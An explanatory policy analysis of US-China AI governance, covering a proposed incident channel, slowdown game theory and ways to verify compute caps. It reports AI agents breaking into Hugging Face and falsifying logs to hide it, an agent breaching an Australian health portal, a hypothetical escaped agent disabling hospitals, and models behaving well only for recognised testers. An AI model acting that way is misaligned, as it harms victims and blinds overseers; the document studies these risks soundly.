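A bilateral agreement would cover nearly all the companies that build the most capable models, with only two signatures. It could also address matters no company controls, such as who decides to use a weapon. Governments can offer concessions on chips and tariffs, though Sheehan and McGuire both reject trading chips for safety.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would leave gaps, because it would not automatically apply to a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf. The November chip restrictions were a response to Chinese developers renting computing power abroad. The supply chain also depends on other countries, since the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

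The nuclear powers dealt with a similar problem in stages. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They revised the text after other countries objected to parts of it, then opened it for signature in 1968. Most countries eventually joined, but India never did, partly because the treaty let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. An AI agreement that Washington and Beijing wrote for themselves and then offered to others would invite the same complaint.

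### Many governments

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can impose rules. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

In his September speech to the Council, Amodei asked governments to start with a small agreement, then add ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Pakistan's foreign minister agreed that people must keep control of AI, but his country also warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many poorer countries share that concern, and a rule that only rich companies could afford to follow would confirm it.

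Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models to defend against the attack by OpenAI's models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. A global ban on powerful open models might have left them worse protected. This is one case, and the same model could help an attacker, but it shows why countries without their own frontier developers would want a say.

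Chinese President Xi Jinping promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in 2025, saying it could set rules and make AI a public good, as Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports. The organization launched in July 2026 without any major Western democracy. Its members can agree on training programmes or standards for what they buy, but they can't bind OpenAI or Anthropic while the United States stays out.

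Trump has ruled out a global regulator. *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) quotes him telling the Shenzhen summit on 19 November that "we won't allow that to happen, frankly". He also called AI "almost completely good" in the speech and said people had to manage its bad elements carefully. A day later he spoke of joint guardrails with Xi. His statements reject rules from an international body but leave room for a deal between the two leaders.

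He also accepts groups that Washington leads. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Such a group could help control where chips go, but it can't agree on limits with China, which isn't a member.

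For now, agreements need many signatures only on narrow subjects where nearly every government has the same interest, such as keeping AI out of biological weapons. Limits on the most advanced models depend on two governments, and waiting for 190 to sign would delay those limits without making them much stronger.

### A six-month slowdown without Chinese companies

Suppose the five leading American developers agree that for six months none of them will train a model more capable than today's best, but Chinese companies do not join. The lead, revenues and probabilities in this example are illustrative.

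A seven-month American lead would shrink to one month if the Chinese companies kept their full speed, or to two and a half months if having less to copy slowed them by a quarter.

Everyone, including people in China, gains some safety because the developers can spend six months testing and repairing the models they have. The commercial gains are less even, because the ceiling stops only the leader from improving and lets American companies that are behind catch up. If the five had agreed to work at half speed instead, they would have stayed in roughly the same order, which is closer to Ferguson's moat.

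Chinese companies gain customers as well as time. Global Times compared the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, $3.96 per million output tokens (fragments of text), with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Customers have less reason to pay five times as much for a better model if the difference in quality shrinks. An American developer that stays outside the agreement gains in the same way. Meta might do so, since Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down.

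The five companies can also cheat. Suppose each would earn $10 billion in revenue over the six months if all of them kept the promise, but a company that broke it by releasing a better model would take a quarter of the other four's revenue. That company would double its revenue to $20 billion, and the others would fall to $7.5 billion each. If each company has a 90 percent chance of keeping the promise, independently of the rest, the chance that all five keep it is only 59 percent. With 20 signatories, as at Seoul, it would be 12 percent.

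A company could cheat more quietly by training a better model in secret and releasing it the day after the agreement ends. The companies would have to trust each other's word or let each other's staff into their most sensitive systems. They couldn't safely rely on a penalty in the contract, because a court is unlikely to enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law, and they might well be sued for honoring it.

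A government could fix most of this at home. If Congress ordered every developer above a certain size to hold back, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement, and Meta would have to comply too. Inspectors could examine training records, and fines could remove the reward for cheating. In this example a cheat gains $10 billion, so if inspectors catch half of all cheating, the fine must exceed $20 billion. Washington could also adopt MacCarthy's ban on hosting untested foreign models, although customers in other countries could still use them.

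Washington's domestic powers wouldn't slow China down, so if it acts alone, its best protection is a rule for ending the slowdown early. If Chinese companies keep their full speed and Washington won't let its seven-month lead fall below three months, it has to end the slowdown after four months. If Beijing made a matching promise that Washington could check, the lead would stay at seven months throughout, and Washington could renew the slowdown a month at a time for as long as Chinese developers also held back.

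Only the administration can make that offer to Beijing, and only a law could reliably make all the American companies do their part. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, and Trump had not said whether his guardrails would require any developer to slow down.

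## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

An incident channel needs much less than a slowdown, which would require laws, inspectors and a matching promise from Beijing. For a channel, each government has to find out quickly when an AI system does something dangerous and be willing to tell the other.

The two governments each announced the channel in September 2026 in a single sentence, and neither sentence defines "incident". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

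Bessent has described the channel's scope in different ways. On 20 September he proposed notices about AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In his speech of 10 November he spoke of alerts about serious incidents, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A runaway agent that shut down a hospital would be serious, but officials could disagree about whether it threatened national security.

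### From the developer to the president

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about an incident, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said the most serious incidents should reach the two leaders quickly. Their suggestions can be arranged into five steps.

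| Step | What happens | What was still undecided in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A developer tells its own government that its system has caused serious harm or escaped its control | Who must report in each country, and how soon |
| Judge | Officials estimate how serious the event is and whether it was an accident, a crime or a state's attack | Which agency does this, and whether it can see the developer's records |
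| Decide | If the event passes an agreed threshold, the government warns the other | The threshold |
| Exchange | Named technical staff send a fixed set of facts and answer questions | Who the staff are, and what they may say |
| Escalate | The gravest cases go to the leaders | Which cases, and how fast |

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that such a system doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to accept that both are vulnerable. He is right about setting it up, but using it takes some trust, because the first government to send a warning admits that something under its jurisdiction went wrong.

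### What governments don't yet know

Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an essay for Project Syndicate, that neither of the two governments receives the information it would have to pass on. They consider this a more urgent problem than whether the governments would use the line.

No federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills on this have stalled in Congress. The September White House accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and doesn't require them to notify a regulator. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations mandatory.

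Some states have gone further. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Those deadlines are too slow for a channel meant to reach a rival before it retaliates, though they may suit a regulator who wants to spot patterns. A report to a state office also doesn't automatically reach anyone in Washington.

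China has faster rules for ordinary cyber incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure there have had to report serious ones within an hour. But the rules mainly cover the network that suffers the damage, so Beijing would learn of an incident at a Chinese hospital much sooner than it would learn that a Chinese company's agent had broken into a hospital abroad.

Lee and Hedlin think China's main problem is that different institutions hold authority and expertise. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the state planning agency and the science ministry each oversee part of the industry, and some of them lack technical staff. Many of the most experienced people work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records.

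The American testing centre has expertise but little money. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. Lee and Hedlin want the United States to require binding tests for advanced models and to use outside auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or a government agency. In China, they propose that the Cyberspace Administration set the reporting rules and that technical bodies check the tests.

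Those reforms could take years. A narrower rule would be enough to start the channel. A developer that learns its system has entered someone else's network would have to tell a government duty desk within an hour or two, even if it knows little else, and could send the full report later. Companies will hesitate if that first call can be used against them in court, so the rule should say that an honest early report is not an admission of fault. Such a rule is still far off. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that companies had no part in the proposed system.

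### Two incidents as tests

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, VOA reports. OpenAI's August account dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. The detailed public reports came out on 26 August.

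If officials in Beijing had asked on 17 July whether an American company's system had carried out the attack, an honest American official would have had to say that he didn't know. The victim learned of the attack at least four days before the developer did. The channel should therefore let each side ask questions ("We are under attack from these addresses. Is it one of your systems?") as well as report its own incidents, and the side that receives a question needs the power to make its developers check.

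The second incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After the Hugging Face attack became known, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA doesn't say whether the company warned the Australian government or Australian officials found the agent themselves. The answer would show whether developers tell foreign victims voluntarily.

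Whether either incident would have triggered a warning to Beijing depends on the threshold.

| Possible threshold | Hugging Face | Australian health portal |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country (Triolo) | Met, since the agents attacked a company in the United States | Not met, unless the agent also passed through American or Chinese systems |
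| Serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown (Chan) | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| A threat to national security (Bessent's September proposal) | Arguable | Arguable for Australia, unlikely for China |
| Damage or intrusion in the rival's own country | Met only if the agents reached Chinese users' accounts or data | Not met |

Triolo's threshold covers the Hugging Face attack but would also cover many trivial break-ins. Chan's would reserve the channel for real emergencies, but would have excluded the most alarming agent incident of the year. A reasonable compromise is to require an urgent warning when an agent has entered systems in the other country or is still out of control, and a slower report for anything else that shows a new kind of failure. An urgent call to Beijing would have been pointless by 20 July because the attack was over. But a Chinese developer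 that ran similar exercises would have benefited from learning that a large group of agents could attack an outside company together and tamper with the records.

Neither kind of report would cover the Australian case, because a line between Washington and Beijing doesn't oblige anyone to tell the country where the damage happened. An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical reverse case, in which China learns that a third country's AI is gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China might then want to call Washington, and the two might have only minutes to act. The channel's terms should therefore let either side report a danger regardless of where the AI comes from.

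### When half the warnings are false

A low threshold produces false alarms even if officials screen reports well. Suppose developers and victims in one country report 200 suspicious events in a year, and 10 of them are real AI accidents. Suppose also that screening catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 190, or 9.5 events on average. The rival would then receive an average of 18.5 warnings, about 51 percent of them false.

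The screeners correctly classified 95 percent of the harmless events, but false warnings still outnumbered true ones because harmless events were 19 times as common as accidents. If a new law made companies report every oddity, and the same 10 accidents were among 2,000 events, the same screening would produce 9 true warnings and about 100 false ones.

Whether a warning that is only 49 percent likely to be true is worth sending depends on who receives it. Let *b* be the benefit of a true warning, *c* the cost of a false one and *p* the probability that the warning is true. Sending it is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means:

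**p must be greater than c ÷ (b + c)**

When one technical desk sends a note to another, a false alarm might waste an afternoon (*c* = 1) and a true one might save a hospital a week of trouble (*b* = 20). The warning is then worth sending if *p* is above about 5 percent, so 49 percent is more than enough. A false alarm does much more harm when the warning is a call that wakes two presidents and puts armed forces on edge. If *c* is 60 and *b* is still 20, *p* has to be above 75 percent.

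Another check can close that gap. Suppose different staff examine the 18.5 warnings, confirming 90 percent of the true ones and wrongly confirming 20 percent of the false ones. That leaves about 8.1 true and 1.9 false warnings, so 81 percent are true. The check takes time and misses almost one real accident in ten, but the technical desks have already shared the rejected cases, so they have something to work from if one turns out to be real.

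Sisson's exception for nuclear command systems fits the same formula. A true warning there might prevent a war, which raises *b*. If *b* rises to 540 while *c* stays at 60, leaders should hear of any warning with more than a 10 percent chance of being true, and the first screening is good enough. The agreement could therefore let the technical desks send warnings marked as unconfirmed, and reserve calls between leaders for confirmed cases and any suspected intrusion into nuclear command.

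### What the message says and who sends it

A first notice should be short enough to write in minutes. It could state:

- when the event began and whether the system is still running
- which networks in the other country it entered, as far as the sender knows
- whether it belongs to a company, a research institute or the armed forces
- that no official ordered it, if that is true
- what the victims should do at once
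- how sure the sender is, and when the next message will come

The list of affected networks matters most for credibility. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote in November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial alone would not be enough, since an attacker would also deny it. But the victim can check the list against its own records, and a cover story has to match everything the victim later finds. After the Hugging Face attack, developers also have to keep copies of their logs where the agents can't alter them, or the sender may unknowingly pass on false information.

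By early December, neither government had said who would write these messages. Triolo suggests existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. The American testing centre is a natural choice, although it would need money to staff a desk overnight. The Super Intelligence Force would be an awkward choice because it answers to the director of national intelligence, and Chinese officials would assume that anything they told it went to intelligence agencies. In China, the Cyberspace Administration has authority over the companies, but its officials would need to work alongside engineers from the technical institutes.

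The channel should connect to an office with permanent staff. KJZZ reported that Trump replaced the White House's cyber director in November after a series of technology outages. A channel that depended on that official's phone would have lost its American contact that week.

### A hospital network fails

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes and disables the records and scheduling systems of a group of Chinese hospitals.

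| Hour | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospitals lose their systems and switch to paper | The same |
| 2 | Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to servers in the United States | They do the same, and the Chinese desk asks the American one whether it knows of a system behind it |
| 3 | The company notices the agent and stops it, and its lawyers discuss whom to tell | The company stops the agent and calls the American desk |
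| 5 | Security officials in Beijing suspect an American intelligence operation | The American desk reports that a civilian test agent was responsible, and lists the networks it entered |
| 7 | China's embassy asks the State Department, which knows nothing and says so | Chinese engineers match the list with the hospitals' records and ask whether any copies are still running |
| 10 | Beijing approves a retaliatory intrusion into an American network | The American desk answers that none are, and passes on the company's advice for repairing the systems |
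| 20 | American officials see what looks like an unprovoked attack | Most of the hospitals' systems work again |
| 30 | The company makes a public statement | The two governments publish an agreed account |

Without the channel, Beijing approves retaliation for an attack that no government ordered, even though nobody lies. The State Department's honest answer at hour 7 makes things worse because it looks like a cover-up to Beijing. With the channel, the explanation arrives five hours before Beijing decides whether to retaliate.

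That margin depends on the company noticing its agent at hour 3. If it took a week, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, an unprompted notice would reach Beijing more than six days after the retaliation. The Chinese desk's question at hour 2 guards against this delay by giving American officials a reason to call every large developer and cloud provider at once. Even the reply "we don't know yet, and are checking" would be more informative to Beijing than silence.

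The example also assumes that the two governments have hours to respond, but an incident in a military network might leave much less time. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warn that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Jiang wants a separate military hotline for incidents involving AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. They could add AI incidents to it. The civilian and military desks would still need a way to hand cases to each other, since at hour 2 nobody knows whether a case is civilian or military.

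### Lessons from Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The following summer the two governments opened a direct line. It carried typed messages instead of speech, which gave translators and leaders time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour. In the line's first crisis, the Middle East war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that the American aircraft suddenly flying towards the eastern Mediterranean were going to investigate an Israeli attack on an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. An AI notice would similarly explain something that the other side can already see and might misread.

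The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with more routine trouble between American and Soviet warships, which had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required advance notice of dangerous exercises and set up a yearly meeting where naval officers privately reviewed the year's incidents. It didn't limit the size of either navy. The meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War, partly because the officers had a professional interest in avoiding collisions. Engineers who run large AI systems have a similar interest in avoiding accidents, and a yearly review of real cases would show them which parts of the channel had been too slow.

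The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Their staff work day and night, sending notices in fixed formats about events such as planned missile launches, but they don't negotiate. Because they send so many routine messages, each side knows that the equipment works and that someone is at the other end. An AI channel that handled only emergencies might sit unused for a year, so its staff would need regular drills to be sure of the same things.

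In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents too. This is the nearest precedent for an AI channel, but not an encouraging one. The best-known use came in October 2016, when the Obama administration sent Moscow a warning about interference in the American election. The centres delivered the message, but it was an accusation, and a channel used that way won't do much to clear up accidents.

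### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals, set up in 1998, and a military link, added in 2008. Lawfare suggests that an AI hotline could build on them, but their record is poor. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get a senior official on the phone. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that the hotline had rung "in an empty room". In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

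Even when the equipment works, Chinese officials generally can't speak to Americans in a crisis until their leaders have settled on a position, which may take days. The AI channel can avoid this delay if the leaders approve its rules in advance. A duty officer could then acknowledge a notice within, say, 15 minutes and answer a fixed list of factual questions without new instructions. Some Chinese strategists also think that a reliable crisis line would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China. That concern applies less to an AI accident, which gives neither side a reason to deploy ships.

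Political disputes have also interrupted the scheduled talks. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues and suspended talks on climate and drugs. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks in response to American weapons sales to Taiwan. The US has also put off talks, as when its secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon.

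Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, stays narrow and offers both sides something of value. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. It is the right kind of forum, but Beijing cancelled it along with other dialogues in 2022, and its working group didn't meet again until April 2024. Regular meetings therefore make a dialogue easier to revive but don't protect it from being cut off.

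Governments find it convenient to cancel meetings because doing so is visible and causes little disruption. The agreement should therefore state that the duty desks stay open even if ministers suspend their dialogue. There is some precedent for this. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement. Triolo told VOA that an AI channel could also remain useful in tense periods, and that its durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

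A narrow channel would also face less opposition in Washington. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes any agreement that would limit American developers, but accepts crisis channels because they would not constrain anyone. It warns that talks can drift toward limits, noting that the naval limits of the 1920s and the ban on biological weapons both began with discussions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has similarly said that dialogue must not drift toward "global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). If officials tried to use the incident desks to negotiate limits on AI, they would risk turning people who now tolerate the channel against it.

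### Signs that the channel is failing

Silence is the easiest warning sign to detect. If one desk repeatedly misses drills or takes hours to acknowledge a test message, it is unlikely to do better in a crisis. Both sides should also worry if no real notices are sent. AI agents broke into at least two outside organisations in 2026. If such incidents continue and neither side sends a notice for a year, either the reporting threshold is too high or someone is withholding notices.

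Officials can find out why a notice was late by recording when the developer learned of the incident, when its government did, and when the rival government did. If the longest delay came before the developer knew, as in July, the developer needs better monitoring. If it came between the developer and its government, the reporting rule needs to be stricter. If officials knew and waited until journalists had the story, the other side will reasonably doubt the next notice as well.

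The channel may also fail if a government uses it to assign blame. On 8 September three American agencies formally accused six Chinese companies of distillation campaigns, and 12 days later Bessent proposed the notification system. If an admission sent over the channel appeared in an accusation like that, or in a Chinese state newspaper, the sender would probably not report the next accident. The two governments could agree to keep notices confidential for a fixed period and not to use them as grounds for sanctions. Each could still act on evidence it gathered itself.

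If one side used the channel to spy, its questions would reveal this, as they would in talks on defining an incident. Staff who ask what else the model can do, or which agency is handling the case, are no longer trying to protect their country's hospitals. They might also send many trivial warnings to see how fast the other side reacts and whom it consults. An official who notices this can refuse those questions and keep answering the ones on the agreed list, so the two sides have good reason to write the list before the first incident.

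## Agreeing on limits and checking them

Unlike an incident channel, a limit restricts what each side can build, so before either government accepts one, it will ask how it would find out if the other cheated. That depends heavily on what the limit covers.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which AI agreements governments could verify now and which after five years of serious effort. They think governments can't yet verify detailed rules for the computing inside data centres, but could after such an effort. They rate the prospects for verifying agreements on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" in five years. The table extends their reasoning to four possible limits, starting with the easiest to check.

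| Limit | What the other side has to find out | Prospects today | Prospects after several years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Whether the developer ran the agreed tests on the model it released | Partial: outsiders can test released models themselves | Good, if data centres can prove which model they run |
| Cap the computing used to train a model | How much work each large group of chips did, and on what | Rough: outside signs reveal only big sites | Good for known data centres, weaker for hidden ones |
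| Halt some kinds of development | All of the above, and what researchers are working on | Poor | Good for large training runs, poor for research |
| Keep people in charge of military decisions | How officers use software inside secret command systems | Almost none | Still very limited |

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only on the limit in the last row, which is also the one that costs them least.

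### Human control of weapons

Both governments put the Lima understanding of November 2024 in writing. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed this. Jake Sullivan said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

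The wording covers only the final decision. Each side may still use AI to detect an incoming attack or advise the person who decides, and a false alarm from such a system could also start a war. The leaders called only for prudence and responsibility on military AI in general.

The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is much less well documented, because it rests on Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included it, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention military decisions.

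Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a person. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first version but not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough.

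Even a precisely worded agreement would be nearly impossible to check from outside, because human control depends on software settings and officers' habits inside command systems that both countries guard closely. An inspector who confirmed that a person must approve a launch might also learn how an enemy could block that approval. Staff could switch the software to automatic after the inspection. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds may also leave the same records as one who considers each carefully.

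The Lima promise is still fairly believable, because neither leader gains much by letting a machine start a nuclear war. The temptation to hand decisions to AI is greater in conventional fighting, where speed can win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. He said that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war. Officers from both countries could develop such scenarios together without revealing how their systems work.

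### Tests before release

A promise to test models before release is easier to check, because the rival can try the released model itself. If an American company says its model refuses to help with pathogens, Chinese testers can ask it for such help and see whether it refuses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that these checks don't reach models that a developer or an army uses only internally, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and make the model behave well for them.

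Closing these gaps requires access to unreleased models, which developers don't want rivals to see. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, recently demonstrated one solution. They inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without showing each other the data. The demonstration relied on *confidential computing*, a feature of some recent Nvidia chips that keeps data hidden even while the chip works on it.

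Harack thinks companies and testing institutes could use this approach widely today. But the participants wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it didn't test the method against a determined cheat. Harack warns that the United States or China might well defeat current versions if either tried hard. The method therefore suits commercial models better than military ones.

The two governments haven't promised each other any tests. Bessent expects them to exchange testing methods, which might give them a common test, but neither would have to use it.

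### Checking what happens in a data centre

Governments can check limits on training because large models need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few factories. Baker and colleagues, whose RAND working paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, write that inspectors must establish both that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and that the country has no other large group of chips. A country that wants to cheat will exploit the weaker check, so even perfect monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if the country can easily hide another one.

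The search for hidden sites can begin with chip records. Inspectors compare the number of chips that factories shipped to a country with the number it declares. Satellite images and electricity data help locate large buildings that might hold any undeclared chips, and a government can collect much of this information without its rival's permission. On-site inspectors can then count the chips and see how the operator has connected them.

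None of this reveals what the chips are computing, so inspectors also need hardware that can verify it. A manufacturer can design a chip to record its own work. Engineers can also add devices around existing chips, such as taps on the network cables or sensors that measure power use, and compare the readings with the declared work.

Neither country would let the other read its models. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that the hardware produce a short digital fingerprint of all the code and data it handles. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents. The developer then brings the originals to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. A program there confirms that the originals match the fingerprints, checks them against the agreed rules and reports only whether the developer complied.

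Staff may report secret projects that the devices miss. Suppose 200 people know about such a project, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87 percent. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 percent. Whistleblower programmes therefore depend on how well they protect people from their own government, and this protection is hardest to provide in the countries where inspectors most need whistleblowers.

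### Which methods are ready

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of data centres | Ready | A government can leave a site out |
| Chip records | Usable for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Smuggling, and chips that a country makes at home |
| Power data and satellite images | Ready | They show where a site is, not what it computes |
| On-site inspection | Possible now if governments agree | Inspectors see only the sites they know about |
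| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready | Staff may be loyal, frightened or good at lying |
| Network taps and sensors | Need research, then perhaps several months to build and install | A skilled cheat can probably get round today's designs |
| New features inside chips | Several years | Each side may suspect a hidden backdoor in the other's chips |

Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. They expect cheaters to be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Open problems include how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared, and how to tell whether a chip matches its published design.

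Harack and colleagues say that focused efforts might design, build and deploy devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to make enough new chips to replace a meaningful share of the old ones. They expect a full system for data centres to take "a few years" of serious work.

The estimate of several months is the least secure. Harack and colleagues themselves say that using the network devices at large scale raises unanswered questions about cost, difficulty and time. Their longer estimate, of a few years, also depends on political will, which was still missing when Harack repeated the estimate in April 2026. Those years begin when governments start funding the research, so a government that might want a cap in 2030 should fund it now, even if it doesn't want a cap yet.

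*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which people try to evade a proposed verification system. It also calls for research on enforcement, which engineers can't supply.

### The size of a large training run

Suppose the two governments ban training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the level at which China's draft export rules would require a licence. A developer wants to finish a run of that size in 90 days with chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. These are assumed values that illustrate the scale.

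- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- Dividing by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives about 32,000 chips.
- At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips need about 45 megawatts.

That is roughly the average consumption of 37,000 American homes. A site that size is hard to hide from people who watch power lines and cooling equipment. A steelworks can use as much electricity, so power use alone doesn't prove what a site is for, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

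Chip records have to be accurate to be much help. If factories shipped two million chips to a country and it declares 1.9 million, only 5 percent are missing. Some may be broken or in storage, but 100,000 chips would be enough for three forbidden runs at once.

Now suppose inspectors visit a random tenth of the declared sites each quarter and always recognise a violation. One forbidden site has a 90 percent chance of being missed each quarter, and a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of being missed all year. The inspectors therefore have a 34 percent chance of finding it within the year, just above the one-third that deterred cheating in the simplest race example. To raise this to two-thirds, they would have to visit about 24 percent of the sites each quarter.

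These odds hold only if the evidence is still there when the inspectors arrive. If a 90-day run begins and ends within one quarter and leaves no trace, inspectors have only one round in which to find it, and a 10 percent chance of doing so. If a device keeps a permanent record, they can still find the violation months later, which restores the 34 percent chance over a year and can help as much as many extra visits.

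### Why a cap gets harder to check

If the developer spreads the same run over a full year, it needs only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. It can also divide the work among several linked data centres, so that no single site stands out. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that dividing the work will become almost as efficient as training in one place. If they are right, inspectors will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, and visiting a tenth of them will take far more people.

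Better algorithms weaken a cap even when everyone obeys it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match the 10²⁶ model with about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after two years, and with about 400 chips, which might fit in one room, after four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by about as much as two years of usual progress.

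Governments could respond by lowering the cap each year, but a lower cap requires more precise measurement. Suppose sensors at the 32,000-chip site can measure the chips' work only to within 5 percent. The operator could hide the work of 1,600 chips, which in 90 days would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a twentieth of a cap of 10²⁶ operations but five times a cap of 10²⁴.

Secret sites lower the odds of catching a cheat the most, because inspectors can't select a site that isn't on their list. If a cheat is as likely to use an undeclared site as a declared one, the chance of detection falls from 34 percent to 17. Visiting declared sites more often won't catch cheating at undeclared ones. For that, governments need chip records, intelligence and informants.

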